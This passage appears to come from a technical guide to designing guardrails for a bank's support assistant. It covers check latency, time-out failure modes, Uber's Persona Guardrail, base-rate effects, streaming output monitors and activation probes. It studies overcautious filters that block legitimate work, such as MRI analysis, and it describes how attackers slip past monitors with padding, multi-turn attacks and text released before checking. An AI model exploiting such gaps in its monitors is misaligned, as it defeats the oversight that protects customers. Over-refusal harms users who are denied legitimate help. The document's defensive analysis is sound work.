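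Running checks alongside the model wastes computing only on requests that fail the checks. If one message in a thousand breaks a rule, the bank wastes 60 milliseconds of computing on that message but, compared with the second arrangement, saves 110 milliseconds of waiting on each of the other 999. That trade-off works well for a chatbot. In the support assistant, the model may start by producing a tool call, so the application also has to hold the call until the checks finish. Otherwise the assistant could cancel a transfer in response to a message that a check was about to block.

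Average latency doesn't show how often a check is slow. Suppose each of the three checks takes more than 200 milliseconds on 1% of calls, independently of the others. If they run in parallel, each message waits for the slowest check, so about 3% of messages will wait more than 200 milliseconds. This is why operators set targets for P90 or P99 latency, the times within which 90% or 99% of calls finish.

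### Time-outs, and what to do when one expires

An overloaded check might never return a result, so most systems set a time-out. API7's guide to running AWS's guardrails through its AISIX gateway uses a time-out of 2,000 milliseconds. The operator can also choose to wait indefinitely, which seems unwise when a customer is expecting a reply.

When screening runs out of time, the system has to either let the request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). AISIX fails closed by default and has a separate setting for the model's output. TrueFoundry offers both options, along with an audit mode that never blocks. It describes the option that blocks violations but ignores errors as the "safest default", because an outage at the guardrail's provider then doesn't take the application down. OpenAI's library fails open unless the developer turns on strict mode. Its documentation calls this "fail-safe",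 which many engineers would take to mean failing closed.

The right choice depends on the harm that one unscreened message could do. If the investment-advice check breaks, the bank can probably let messages through for an hour, especially if it also checks the answers. But it should not let the assistant move money while the check that approves transfers is down. OpenAI likewise tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if the review of a sensitive action times out.

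Failing open also gives attackers a way around the check. If very long messages make the guard model time out, a customer could get a harmful request through by putting it after ten pages of filler. The operator can prevent this by rejecting messages above a certain length before the check begins.

A time-out also turns slow checks into errors. If the bank sets it at the check's P99 latency, 1% of calls will exceed it on an ordinary day. These messages will be blocked regardless of their content if the system fails closed, or go through unscreened if it fails open. A longer time-out reduces both problems but makes an outage worse, since every customer waits the full time before the check times out. With a 2,000-millisecond limit, a system that fails open during an outage would let every message through unscreened after a two-second delay.

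Failing closed doesn't cover every kind of failure. The AISIX gateway can pass on text in which AWS has masked personal details. If it can't match the masked text to the parts of the request, it sends the original unmasked text, because it might otherwise put words into the wrong message. A bank that chose "fail closed" to protect its customers' details might not expect this.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

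Published figures for input checks in live services are scarce, which makes Uber's account useful. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens messages to Uber's customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. It compares each message with a description of the agent's purpose. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should refuse to give medical advice as well as to leak its instructions.

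Both checks are blocking, so Uber set a limit of 100 milliseconds at P90 for each call to the guard model. The team compared four designs. Matching embeddings was the fastest, but it needed separate stored examples for each agent and often failed on unfamiliar requests. A classifier trained on particular agents did worse on new ones. A hybrid that sent only uncertain cases to a language model was accurate but required maintaining two systems. Uber chose to send every message to a language model, along with a written description of the agent's job, so that one model could serve many agents.

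Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet the 100-millisecond target because of network and serving delays, so Uber turned to models it could run on its own hardware. It chose Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In Uber's selection test, the model approved 99–100% of legitimate requests with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. The smallest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67%, which would have made the service nearly unusable.

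Uber chose a faster model that missed more attacks. It wrongly approved 15% of a set of attacks, compared with 7% for a related model, Qwen3-VL-30B. But Qwen3-VL-30B was slower, at 150 milliseconds, and blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

#### How Uber made the check fast

The guard model outputs only one token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. The instructions and policy are the same every time and make up about 93% of the input tokens, so the engine keeps its work on them in memory. At that share, a 1,000-token prompt would have only about 70 new tokens to process. This works because the fixed text comes first. Shieldstral's format would allow the same saving, since the instruction and question come before the document.

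Uber also limits prompts to 4,096 tokens and rejects longer ones before they reach the GPU. They make up 2.1% of production traffic.

With this design, Pal and colleagues measured the delay on a single accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model:

| Load | Median | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across 5 to 50 queries a second | 19 to 25 ms | 57 to 61 ms | 77 ms at the lowest load, 104 ms at the highest |

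P90 latency stayed well within the target, while P99 reached 100 milliseconds at 30 queries a second. These figures exclude network and application time, so comparing them with those of the hosted models that failed partly because of network delays would be unfair. Each exchange also needs two calls, one for the message and one for the reply. The paper says that the deployed system meets its latency budget "with headroom" but gives no end-to-end measurements.

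#### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

Pal and colleagues built a benchmark, PAGE, to compare ways of describing an agent's job. Its 2,180 messages cover four assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each message is legitimate, an attack, or out-of-domain, meaning harmless but outside the assistant's job, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel. The main comparison uses 2,000 messages, about half of which the guardrail should block.

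| What the guard model receives | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-domain caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| An allowlist of permitted requests | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A blocklist of forbidden requests | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
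| Allowlist and blocklist together | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist fails mainly on out-of-domain requests. Nobody can list everything that a banking assistant shouldn't do, and a request to book a hotel doesn't resemble an attack. An allowlist is easier to write because it only describes what the assistant should do.

The benchmark probably overstates how well the allowlist works, however, because Pal and colleagues based their labels on the same allowlists they gave the guardrail. A message is labeled out of bounds when the allowlist doesn't cover it, which is also the rule the guardrail applies. Real customers make legitimate requests that nobody thought to list. Uber runs new guardrails in shadow mode to find such requests before enforcing them.

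The improvement from revising the list seems more reliable. The team revised the list by studying the guardrail's mistakes, so the new wording could have been fitted to the benchmark. But when they repeated the process on separate halves of the benchmark, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0% on messages not used in the revision.

Results also varied between assistants. The revised allowlist blocked 6.4% of legitimate banking messages but only 0.8% of travel messages. It caught 93.4% of attacks in banking, a smaller share than for any other assistant. The bank in the running example should therefore expect to do worse than the averages, at least at first.

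#### Errors in production, and limits

Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. To measure this, a stronger model classifies samples of traffic without access to the guardrail's decisions, and reviewers check the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes. The 1% also seems to exclude prompts rejected for being too long. If most of those are legitimate, rejecting them blocks more people than the classifier's mistakes do.

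The team also had other language models attack the guardrail over several turns. When an attacker had the full text of the allowlist, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable model. It caught at least 90% in the other scenarios. But the attacking models refused to write 17–71% of the first-turn attacks because of their own safety training, so a determined person might do better.

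Persona Guardrail checks each message separately and doesn't inspect tool calls. Pal and colleagues say their results don't show that it protects against attacks spread over several messages, instructions hidden in retrieved documents, or unauthorised actions midway through a task. For the bank, these gaps include the cancellation of the wrong transfer and the malicious payment reference. Uber's design would work well for keeping the support assistant on the subject of banking, but the bank would still need to check each transfer.

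### How small error rates add up

False positives add up when the bank installs several checks, because a harmless message has to pass all of them. If five checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, about 95.1% of harmless messages (0.99^5) pass all five and the other 4.9% are blocked. To keep the total at 1%, each check would have to block no more than about 0.2% of harmless messages.

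Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the combined false-alarm rate. If all five blocked exactly the same harmless messages, the rate would stay at 1%. But shared mistakes also let more attacks through. Five independent checks that each missed 20% of attacks would together miss about 3 in 10,000. In practice, wording that gets past one guard model may well get past another, and the fifth check may add more false alarms than protection.

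False positives also build up over a conversation. A customer who sends ten harmless messages through a single check with a 1% false positive rate has nearly a 10% chance of being blocked at least once.

### Why most flags can be false

If harmful messages are rare enough, most of the messages that even a single good filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and blocks 1% of harmless ones. The table below shows the results for 100,000 messages.

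| Harmful messages | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 10) | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | About 10 | About 1,000 | 99% |

Every row uses the same filter and differs only in the base rate, which is the share of messages that are harmful. Benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful messages than most services receive, so they understate the share of blocks that would be wrong in deployment. On PAGE, 96% of the revised allowlist's blocks were correct. If only one message in a hundred deserved blocking and the error rates stayed the same, about four blocks in five would be wrong.

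The best choice of guardrail also depends on the base rate, which is the share of messages that should be blocked. On PAGE, adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist prevented 27 wrong approvals and caused 46 more wrong blocks, which a cautious bank might accept. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages should be blocked and the error rates stay the same, adding the blocklist would catch 27 more bad messages and block about 4,500 more good ones.

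Mistral describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated, but calibration on one mix of messages doesn't carry over to another in which violations are much rarer. A score of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean a 97% chance that the customer has broken the rule.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 have had this problem. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (August 2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the service sent 8–9% of its tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and other users reported that the filter treated the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. The complaints are anecdotal, and the 8–9% doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong. But very few people who write about MRI scans are planning an attack, so most of the MRI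 requests blocked by even a fairly accurate filter would be harmless.

A higher threshold alone is unlikely to solve this. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful and the filter still catches 95% of them. For half its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about 1 in 1,050 harmless messages. That is roughly a tenth of the error rate in the table, and few single checks are likely to achieve it. A bank can instead send flagged messages to a slower second check, an arrangement called a cascade, so that most customers whose messages are wrongly flagged face a short delay instead of a refusal.

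## Screening the answer while it is being written

A check on the answer often has only part of the text to work with, unlike a check on the customer's message, because a customer who receives a streamed answer reads the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. Suppose a customer asks whether to move her savings into gold, and the assistant writes, "Many savers in your position would put half their money into gold". The sentence might continue "and you should too" or "but the bank can't advise you on that". A check can distinguish these answers only after the model has written the ending.

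Holding back an answer until it is complete makes the user wait longer to see any of it. For *Working with Streaming Output*, NVIDIA timed 20 requests sent through its guardrail service to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. Part of that gain came from sending text to the user before the guardrail had checked it.

### Four ways to release an answer

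The simplest arrangement is to collect the whole answer, check it once, and then release it or replace it with a prepared message. The check can use the full answer as context, but the customer has to wait for the model to finish. The gateway sold by the security company F5 works this way. Even when an application requests a streamed answer, the gateway collects the stream and returns the answer in one piece after its checks.

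The bank could instead hold back one chunk at a time, such as a sentence or 50 tokens. The model writes a chunk and pauses, the guardrail checks it, the customer receives it, and the model continues. The customer can start reading once the first chunk has been checked and never receives unchecked text, but every check adds a pause.

The model doesn't need to pause if it can write the next chunk during the check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a guard model that works behind a buffer of about one sentence:

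1. The model writes its first sentence into a buffer that the customer can't see.
2. The guard model checks that sentence while the main model writes the next one.
3. If the sentence passes, the customer sees it. The guard model then checks the first two sentences together while the main model writes the third.
4. If a check fails, the system stops the main model and discards the hidden text.

In the fastest arrangement, the system sends each token to the customer as soon as the model produces it, and the guardrail checks a copy. If the copy fails the check, the system stops the stream, but by then the customer has usually received the text that caused the failure.

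### Streaming modes in current products

Amazon Bedrock offers two modes for screening streamed responses, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (as of April 2026). In the default synchronous mode, the guardrail holds one or more chunks until it has scanned them. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking of sensitive information, so a bank that relies on masking has to use the slower synchronous mode. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists the same two modes for ConverseStream, another of Bedrock's streaming calls.

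Microsoft's default mode also buffers text and releases it in chunks after checking. Its alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024) guarantees that a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of a violation. At 3.5 characters per token, that is nearly 290 tokens, which take about 14 seconds to write at 50 milliseconds each. The 200-token reply in the bank example has about 700 characters, so the customer could receive all of it before the warning.

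Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The song's opening words reach the user token by token. The filter then detects protected material in a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters and ends the stream.

Microsoft (2023) originally limited the Asynchronous Filter to approved customers. By April 2026 it was open to everyone, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Some developers choose it because their text otherwise arrives slowly and in big chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* (June 2026), a help page for a programming toolkit, describes this problem and passes on users' advice to switch to the Asynchronous Filter. Switching makes the text arrive more smoothly, but the text is no longer checked before release.

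By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library checks 200 tokens at a time and carries over the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk as context, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* (October 2026). The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, of which only 201 to 400 are new. The overlap lets the guardrail examine a sentence that runs across the boundary. The library releases each chunk to the customer before checking it by default, but a setting can reverse that order.

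These defaults suit long answers better than the bank's short ones. A 200-token reply fits into a single chunk. If the service releases text before checking it, the customer can receive the entire reply before the check starts. If the service checks first, the customer waits ten seconds for the reply to be generated, as they would if the service checked only the finished answer.

Smaller chunks would help, but they give each check less context and require more calls. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as those for invented facts, and warns that 128-token chunks may miss violations that span two chunks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers a gateway plugin for AWS's filters, gives 50 tokens as an example. At that size, a 200-token reply would need four calls. The plugin checks only input by default, so the bank would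 first have to turn on output checks.

Including context from the previous chunk doesn't fully solve the masking problem. Suppose the first eight digits of a card number end one chunk and the other eight begin the next. The first check may not detect half a number and may release it. The second check covers all sixteen digits, but it can't mask the eight already sent to the customer.

OpenAI's Guardrails library doesn't stream by default and finishes every check before showing the answer. If the developer turns streaming on, output checks run while the answer is being displayed, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* (November 2025) warns that prohibited text may briefly appear.

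| Product | Default for answers | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, streaming | Check each chunk, then release it | Release at once, block later chunks |
| Microsoft, streaming | Check each chunk, then release it | Release at once, stop after a warning |
| NeMo Guardrails, streaming | Release each chunk, then check it | Check each chunk, then release it |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Check the whole answer | Release at once, check alongside |

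The vendors give banks different advice. Microsoft recommends checking text before releasing it for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and releasing it before checking for internal development tools and creative writing. NVIDIA recommends streaming for customer support and gives financial institutions as an example, but its sample configuration releases text before checking it. Microsoft's advice seems better for the support assistant, because bad investment advice can do harm as soon as a customer reads it, while a short delay is a minor inconvenience.

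### Text the customer has already read

A guardrail that releases text before checking it can stop the rest of an answer, but it can't take back what the customer has already received. NeMo Guardrails ends the stream with an error message, and NVIDIA leaves the calling application to handle any objectionable text already sent. Microsoft tells developers to have their applications redact such text from the screen.

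Microsoft's stream includes position markers for this purpose. Two mark the start and end of the passage that a filter result covers, and a third marks how far the filter has finished checking. The positions are in characters from the beginning of the prompt, so the application has to work out where the answer begins before it can remove the right words. An application could also use the third marker to hold back text until the filter has finished checking it, which would restore the protection of a buffer but also its delay.

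Redaction works better for some harms than for others. If the assistant insults a customer, removing the insult quickly and apologising may repair most of the damage. But if it lists the steps for forging a payslip, a customer who copied the first five still has them after the app clears the screen. The app should also delete the text from the stored conversation, or it will send the text back to the model with the customer's next message.

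Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover material that the filter flags only after release. In both streaming modes, Microsoft charges for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it.

### How much delay a buffer adds

Yu and colleagues give formulas for the time from the start of writing to the end of the answer. In these formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, D the time for one check, and v the model's speed in tokens per second.

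Check the whole answer: T = N/v + D

Pause to check each chunk: T = N/v + M × D

Check behind a buffer: T = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

N/v is the time the model takes to write the answer without any checks. Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. If the check is faster, Δ is zero, and only the final check adds time, because the model has nothing left to write while that check runs.

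The average answer in the test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, or about 10 tokens per chunk, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Checking the whole answer once adds 36 milliseconds, while pausing for every chunk adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, which is longer than the check, so the buffered arrangement also adds only 36 milliseconds. This holds at any speed up to about 278 tokens per second.

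At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31.25 milliseconds to write, so each of the first 15 checks adds 4.75 milliseconds. The total is 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 milliseconds, probably because they used unrounded inputs.

The formulas cover only the end of the answer, but the customer also has to wait for the first chunk. At 50 milliseconds per token, the times are:

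| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.05 s | 8.00 s |
| Check the whole answer | 8.04 s | 8.04 s |
| Pause to check each chunk | 0.54 s | 8.58 s |
| Check behind a buffer | 0.54 s | 8.04 s |
| Release first, check later | 0.05 s | 8.00 s |

These times are counted from when the model starts writing, after it has processed the prompt. The buffer delays the first words by about half a second, most of which is spent writing ten tokens. Waiting for a 200-token chunk instead would take ten seconds, so chunk size affects the delay here far more than the guard model's speed does.

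A buffer is less useful when the model is very fast. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes the whole 160-token answer in half a second. A single check at the end finishes about 70 milliseconds sooner than the buffered checks, so the bank may as well check an answer that short all at once. A 3,000-token report would still take more than nine seconds to write, so a buffer would be worthwhile.

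Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored answers, not by running a live service. They used the average time per check, but a busy guard model will sometimes be slower. The buffer shortens the wait but adds computation, because each check covers the answer from its beginning. Sixteen checks process 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens of answer text, compared with 160 for a single check. An engine that keeps its earlier work in memory can avoid most of this repetition.

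### How accurate sentence-by-sentence checks are

Most guard models learn from complete answers and can misjudge partial ones. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut unsafe answers off at different points and labelled the text safe before the first harmful sentence and unsafe from that sentence onward. They then trained SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model, on both partial and complete answers.

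Training on partial answers made a large difference. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a version trained only on complete answers caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences, while the full version caught 88.7%. Other guard models raised many false alarms on partial answers. On StreamSafe, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard designed for complete answers flagged 45.4% of safe answers at some point, compared with 12.6% for the streaming version.

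Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers by the end of their second sentence and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. An answer that turned harmful in its sixth sentence would count as a miss on this measure even if SentGuard stopped it immediately. The 90.5% therefore partly reflects how early harm appears in the benchmarks.

The "sentences" are also short because the software splits text at commas as well as full stops, even in decimal numbers and web addresses. It would split "£1,250.00" into three pieces, which could be a problem for a bank.

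The false positive rate is strict in another way, because a safe answer counts as wrongly flagged if any of its partial versions is flagged. If an answer has 16 chunks and the errors are independent, a rate of 7.41% per answer corresponds to about 0.5% per check. At the same rate per check, a 100-chunk answer would have a 38% chance of being wrongly interrupted. Errors on overlapping text are not independent, so the true chance would probably be lower.

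### Why the bank's flag rate would differ

SentGuard interrupted 7.41% of safe test answers, but that figure doesn't predict the bank's flag rate, which covers all traffic. StreamSafe's test set also has a far higher share of unsafe or uncertain answers (517 of 1,200) than the bank's assistant would write. As with input checks, a larger share of flags would therefore be wrong at the bank than in the test.

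The false positive rate would probably be different at the bank, because benchmark designers often choose safe answers that resemble unsafe ones. A discussion of poisons in a detective novel is harder to classify than an answer about a branch's opening hours. SentGuard's results vary with the material, from 4.5% false positives on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, another public benchmark. Most of the bank's answers are probably easier to classify than those in either benchmark.

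SentGuard's eight categories of harm include violence, self-harm and disclosure of personal details, but not investment advice. It also has an "uncertain" verdict, which counted as unsafe in these tests. The bank could let uncertain text through to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more harmful answers. Running SentGuard in shadow mode on the bank's own traffic would show how often each setting would interrupt customers.

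### Checking every token with Qwen3Guard

Some guardrails classify the answer at every token. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, first checks the customer's message, then receives each token of the answer as the main model produces it and labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict the service needs to be. The guardrail comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

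The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that consists of a Qwen3 language model and two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's message and one for the answer. The guard keeps a running record of the conversation, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole answer for each new token. It runs separately from the model that writes the answer, whereas probes use that model's activations.

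Training it required a label for each token, and people can't easily say which word makes an answer harmful. Qwen automated the labelling:

1. For each token in a harmful answer, several language models continued the text from that point.
2. The version of Qwen3Guard for complete answers checked the results. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial.
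3. A larger model judged the text up to that token without guessing what came next.
4. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary. Every token before it received the label "safe", and every token from it onwards received the answer's original label.

Suppose an answer begins, "To forge a payslip, start by". Most continuations might be harmful, but the words so far contain no usable instruction, so the larger model should judge them safe. The boundary would come when the first instruction becomes clear. Labelling tokens this way is laborious. The title of *NExT-Guard* (2026) indicates that this rival system needs no training or token labels.

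Verdicts on single tokens can be unstable, so in Qwen's tests an answer counted as unsafe only after two consecutive tokens failed the check. With that rule, the streaming version, which can stop an answer halfway through, scored only about two points lower on average than the version that checks complete answers.

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Across four benchmarks, excluding StreamSafe, which they built themselves, SentGuard caught an average of 90.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their false positive rates were close, at 8.1% and 8.5%. Whole clauses seem easier to judge than single tokens, although SentGuard's training on partial answers may account for some of the difference.

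### Forecasting where an answer is heading

Qwen's labels mark the point where an answer has already become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead trained a guard model, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. Their example is the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that detects when an answer has become harmful may pass this opening because it contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

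To produce the training scores, the team took a partial answer and had four language models write four continuations each. An existing guard model scored the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

v = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o₁₆) / 16

Here o₁ to o₁₆ are the scores for the completed answers. If 12 of the scores were 1 and the other four were 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" would get a low target even if it came from a harmful answer, because most texts that begin with "The" are harmless. StreamGuard learns to predict this average from the partial text, so it doesn't need to generate continuations in use.

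Kavumba and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter versions on 813 unsafe answers. They counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the sentence in which the harm began. This measures timing better than counting sentences from the start of the answer, although the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the cases.

| Guard model | On time | Late | Missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged, in a separate test |
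|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Qwen's own 4-billion-parameter version missed fewer, about 51 (6.3%), so forecasting seems to help only modestly. StreamGuard was also trained on scores from a Qwen3Guard model, so it may share some of that model's errors.

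The main objection to forecasting is that it can stop an answer for something the model would never have written. Suppose the bank's assistant begins, "Fraudsters forge payslips by", and would have gone on to explain how to spot a fake. StreamGuard bases its estimate on how four other models tend to continue such an answer, and the bank's model might be less likely than they are to write something harmful. The choice of models matters. When the team used continuations from only one Llama model, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% for only one Qwen model.

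Averaging gives some protection against false positives. Training on the most harmful continuation instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false positives from 4.5% to 6.8%.

#### Keeping up with the model

A guard model that checks every token has to work about as fast as the main model writes. Kavumba and colleagues divide the time per verdict, r, by the time per token, g, to get a ratio ρ = r/g. The number of extra tokens that reach the customer after an unsafe token, while the verdict is still on its way, is roughly:

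L = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

The brackets around ρ mean rounding up to a whole number. If the guard model takes 15 milliseconds and the main model writes a token every 10, ρ is 1.5 and one extra token gets out. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token.

On NVIDIA's H100 processors, versions of StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated a token every 9.8 milliseconds, and the 70-billion-parameter version every 99.2 milliseconds. The largest StreamGuard could therefore only just keep up with the smaller Llama. These times are averages, so a slightly slow verdict would let a token through unchecked. A 1-billion-parameter StreamGuard took 3.2 milliseconds and was on time for 92.9% of unsafe answers, but it wrongly flagged 6.3% of safe ones in the separate test.

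Fast verdicts limit only what the customer receives after the alarm, so if the alarm comes at the end of a harmful sentence, the customer already has most of it. The bank could reduce this risk by combining forecasting with a one-sentence buffer, so that an alarm anywhere in the sentence would keep all of it off the screen.

### Images and live voice

Images are easier to check before release because most people have little use for a half-finished picture. The service can generate the complete image, run a classifier on it and then show or withhold it, which adds only the classifier's running time to the wait. Microsoft's filter, for example, works alongside the DALL-E image models. A service that shows previews while the image forms loses some of this advantage, because it must check each preview or risk showing something it will later block.

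A live voice assistant has to start speaking before its full answer has been written and checked. The bank's 200-token reply is about 150 words, or around a minute of speech, and a caller who hears nothing while the system prepares and checks all of it may well hang up.

If the assistant writes text first and then converts it to speech, the bank can use the same sentence buffer as for a chatbot. The model writes roughly six times as fast as the assistant speaks, so the bank can check each later sentence while the caller is still listening to an earlier one, and the caller notices a delay only at the beginning.

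Models that generate sound directly are harder to screen. Yu and colleagues point out that harmful content can unfold continuously in audio, without clear sentence boundaries, and SentGuard works only on text. A system could check a transcript of the sound, but this adds another delay and loses the tone of voice, which may be what makes a sentence threatening. If the check finds a problem after the words have played, the assistant can stop talking or correct itself, but the caller has already heard them.

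## Screening with the model's own internal signals

Guard models such as Shieldstral and SentGuard duplicate work, because they process text that the main model is processing anyway. A probe avoids most of that duplication. It is a very small classifier that computes a harm score from numbers the main model has already produced. Anthropic and Google both published detailed accounts of probes in January 2026. Both designs use the probe mainly to decide which conversations need a check that takes more compute.

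### From activations to a harm score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, which depend on the token and the text before it. The next layer uses these numbers in its calculation, and the final layer's numbers determine which token the model writes next. A probe reuses these activations, which the model normally discards after one use, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of its system.

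The simplest design is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The developer chooses w and b by training the probe on labelled conversations. For example, with three activations (0.5, −1 and 2), weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and b = −2, the total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

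Scores for single tokens can be erratic. If a bank customer asks, "How do I kill this standing order?", the score might jump at "kill" and fall again at the next word. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, smoothed the scores with an exponential moving average:

m_t = α × p_t + (1 − α) × m_(t−1)

The average starts at 0, and α was 0.5, so each new average is half the new score plus half the previous average. The highest average in the text becomes the final score. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The moving average peaks at about 0.49, below a threshold of 0.6. If the scores stay at 0.9 after the third token, the average reaches 0.69 at the fourth and the probe flags the text. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms but slightly delays detection.

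In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the totals before converting them into scores. During training they averaged over the last 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows worked less well. At inference time they used a moving average, which requires storing only one number per conversation instead of 16.

#### Training on labels for whole conversations

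The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because the opening is labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's smoothed total, z, is highest:

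weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions)

With τ set to 1, if the totals at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets more than 99% of the weight. In the harmful conversation, training therefore concentrates on the passage about weapons and barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily. That suits a streaming service, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

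### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. For the bank's 200-token reply, the probe needs about 75 million operations and the guard model needs about 1.6 trillion.

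The comparison leaves out the computation of the activations, which is fair only because the main model has to compute them anyway to answer the customer. If the bank ran a second model just to probe it, the reduction in computation would disappear.

A probe is also well suited to screening an answer during streaming, because its score for a token is available almost as soon as the main model has processed that token. A separate classifier has to run at least one pass of its own first.

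In the 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. They also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, reusing all the layers below it. This matched the performance of a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, using an illustrative 4% or so of the main model's compute. (Anthropic keeps the true figures confidential.) The retrained layer seems efficient compared with a separate classifier, but it still uses far more compute than a probe.

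A third variant adds a short question to the end of the text and probes the activations at the question's last token. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) runs a 29-token question on a separate branch of the model's cached computation, so the engine doesn't process the customer's message twice. Adding the question consistently improved detection of malicious inputs. At low false positive rates, it worked best when the question named the real categories, "malicious" and "benign", instead of placeholders.

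### From two classifiers to one

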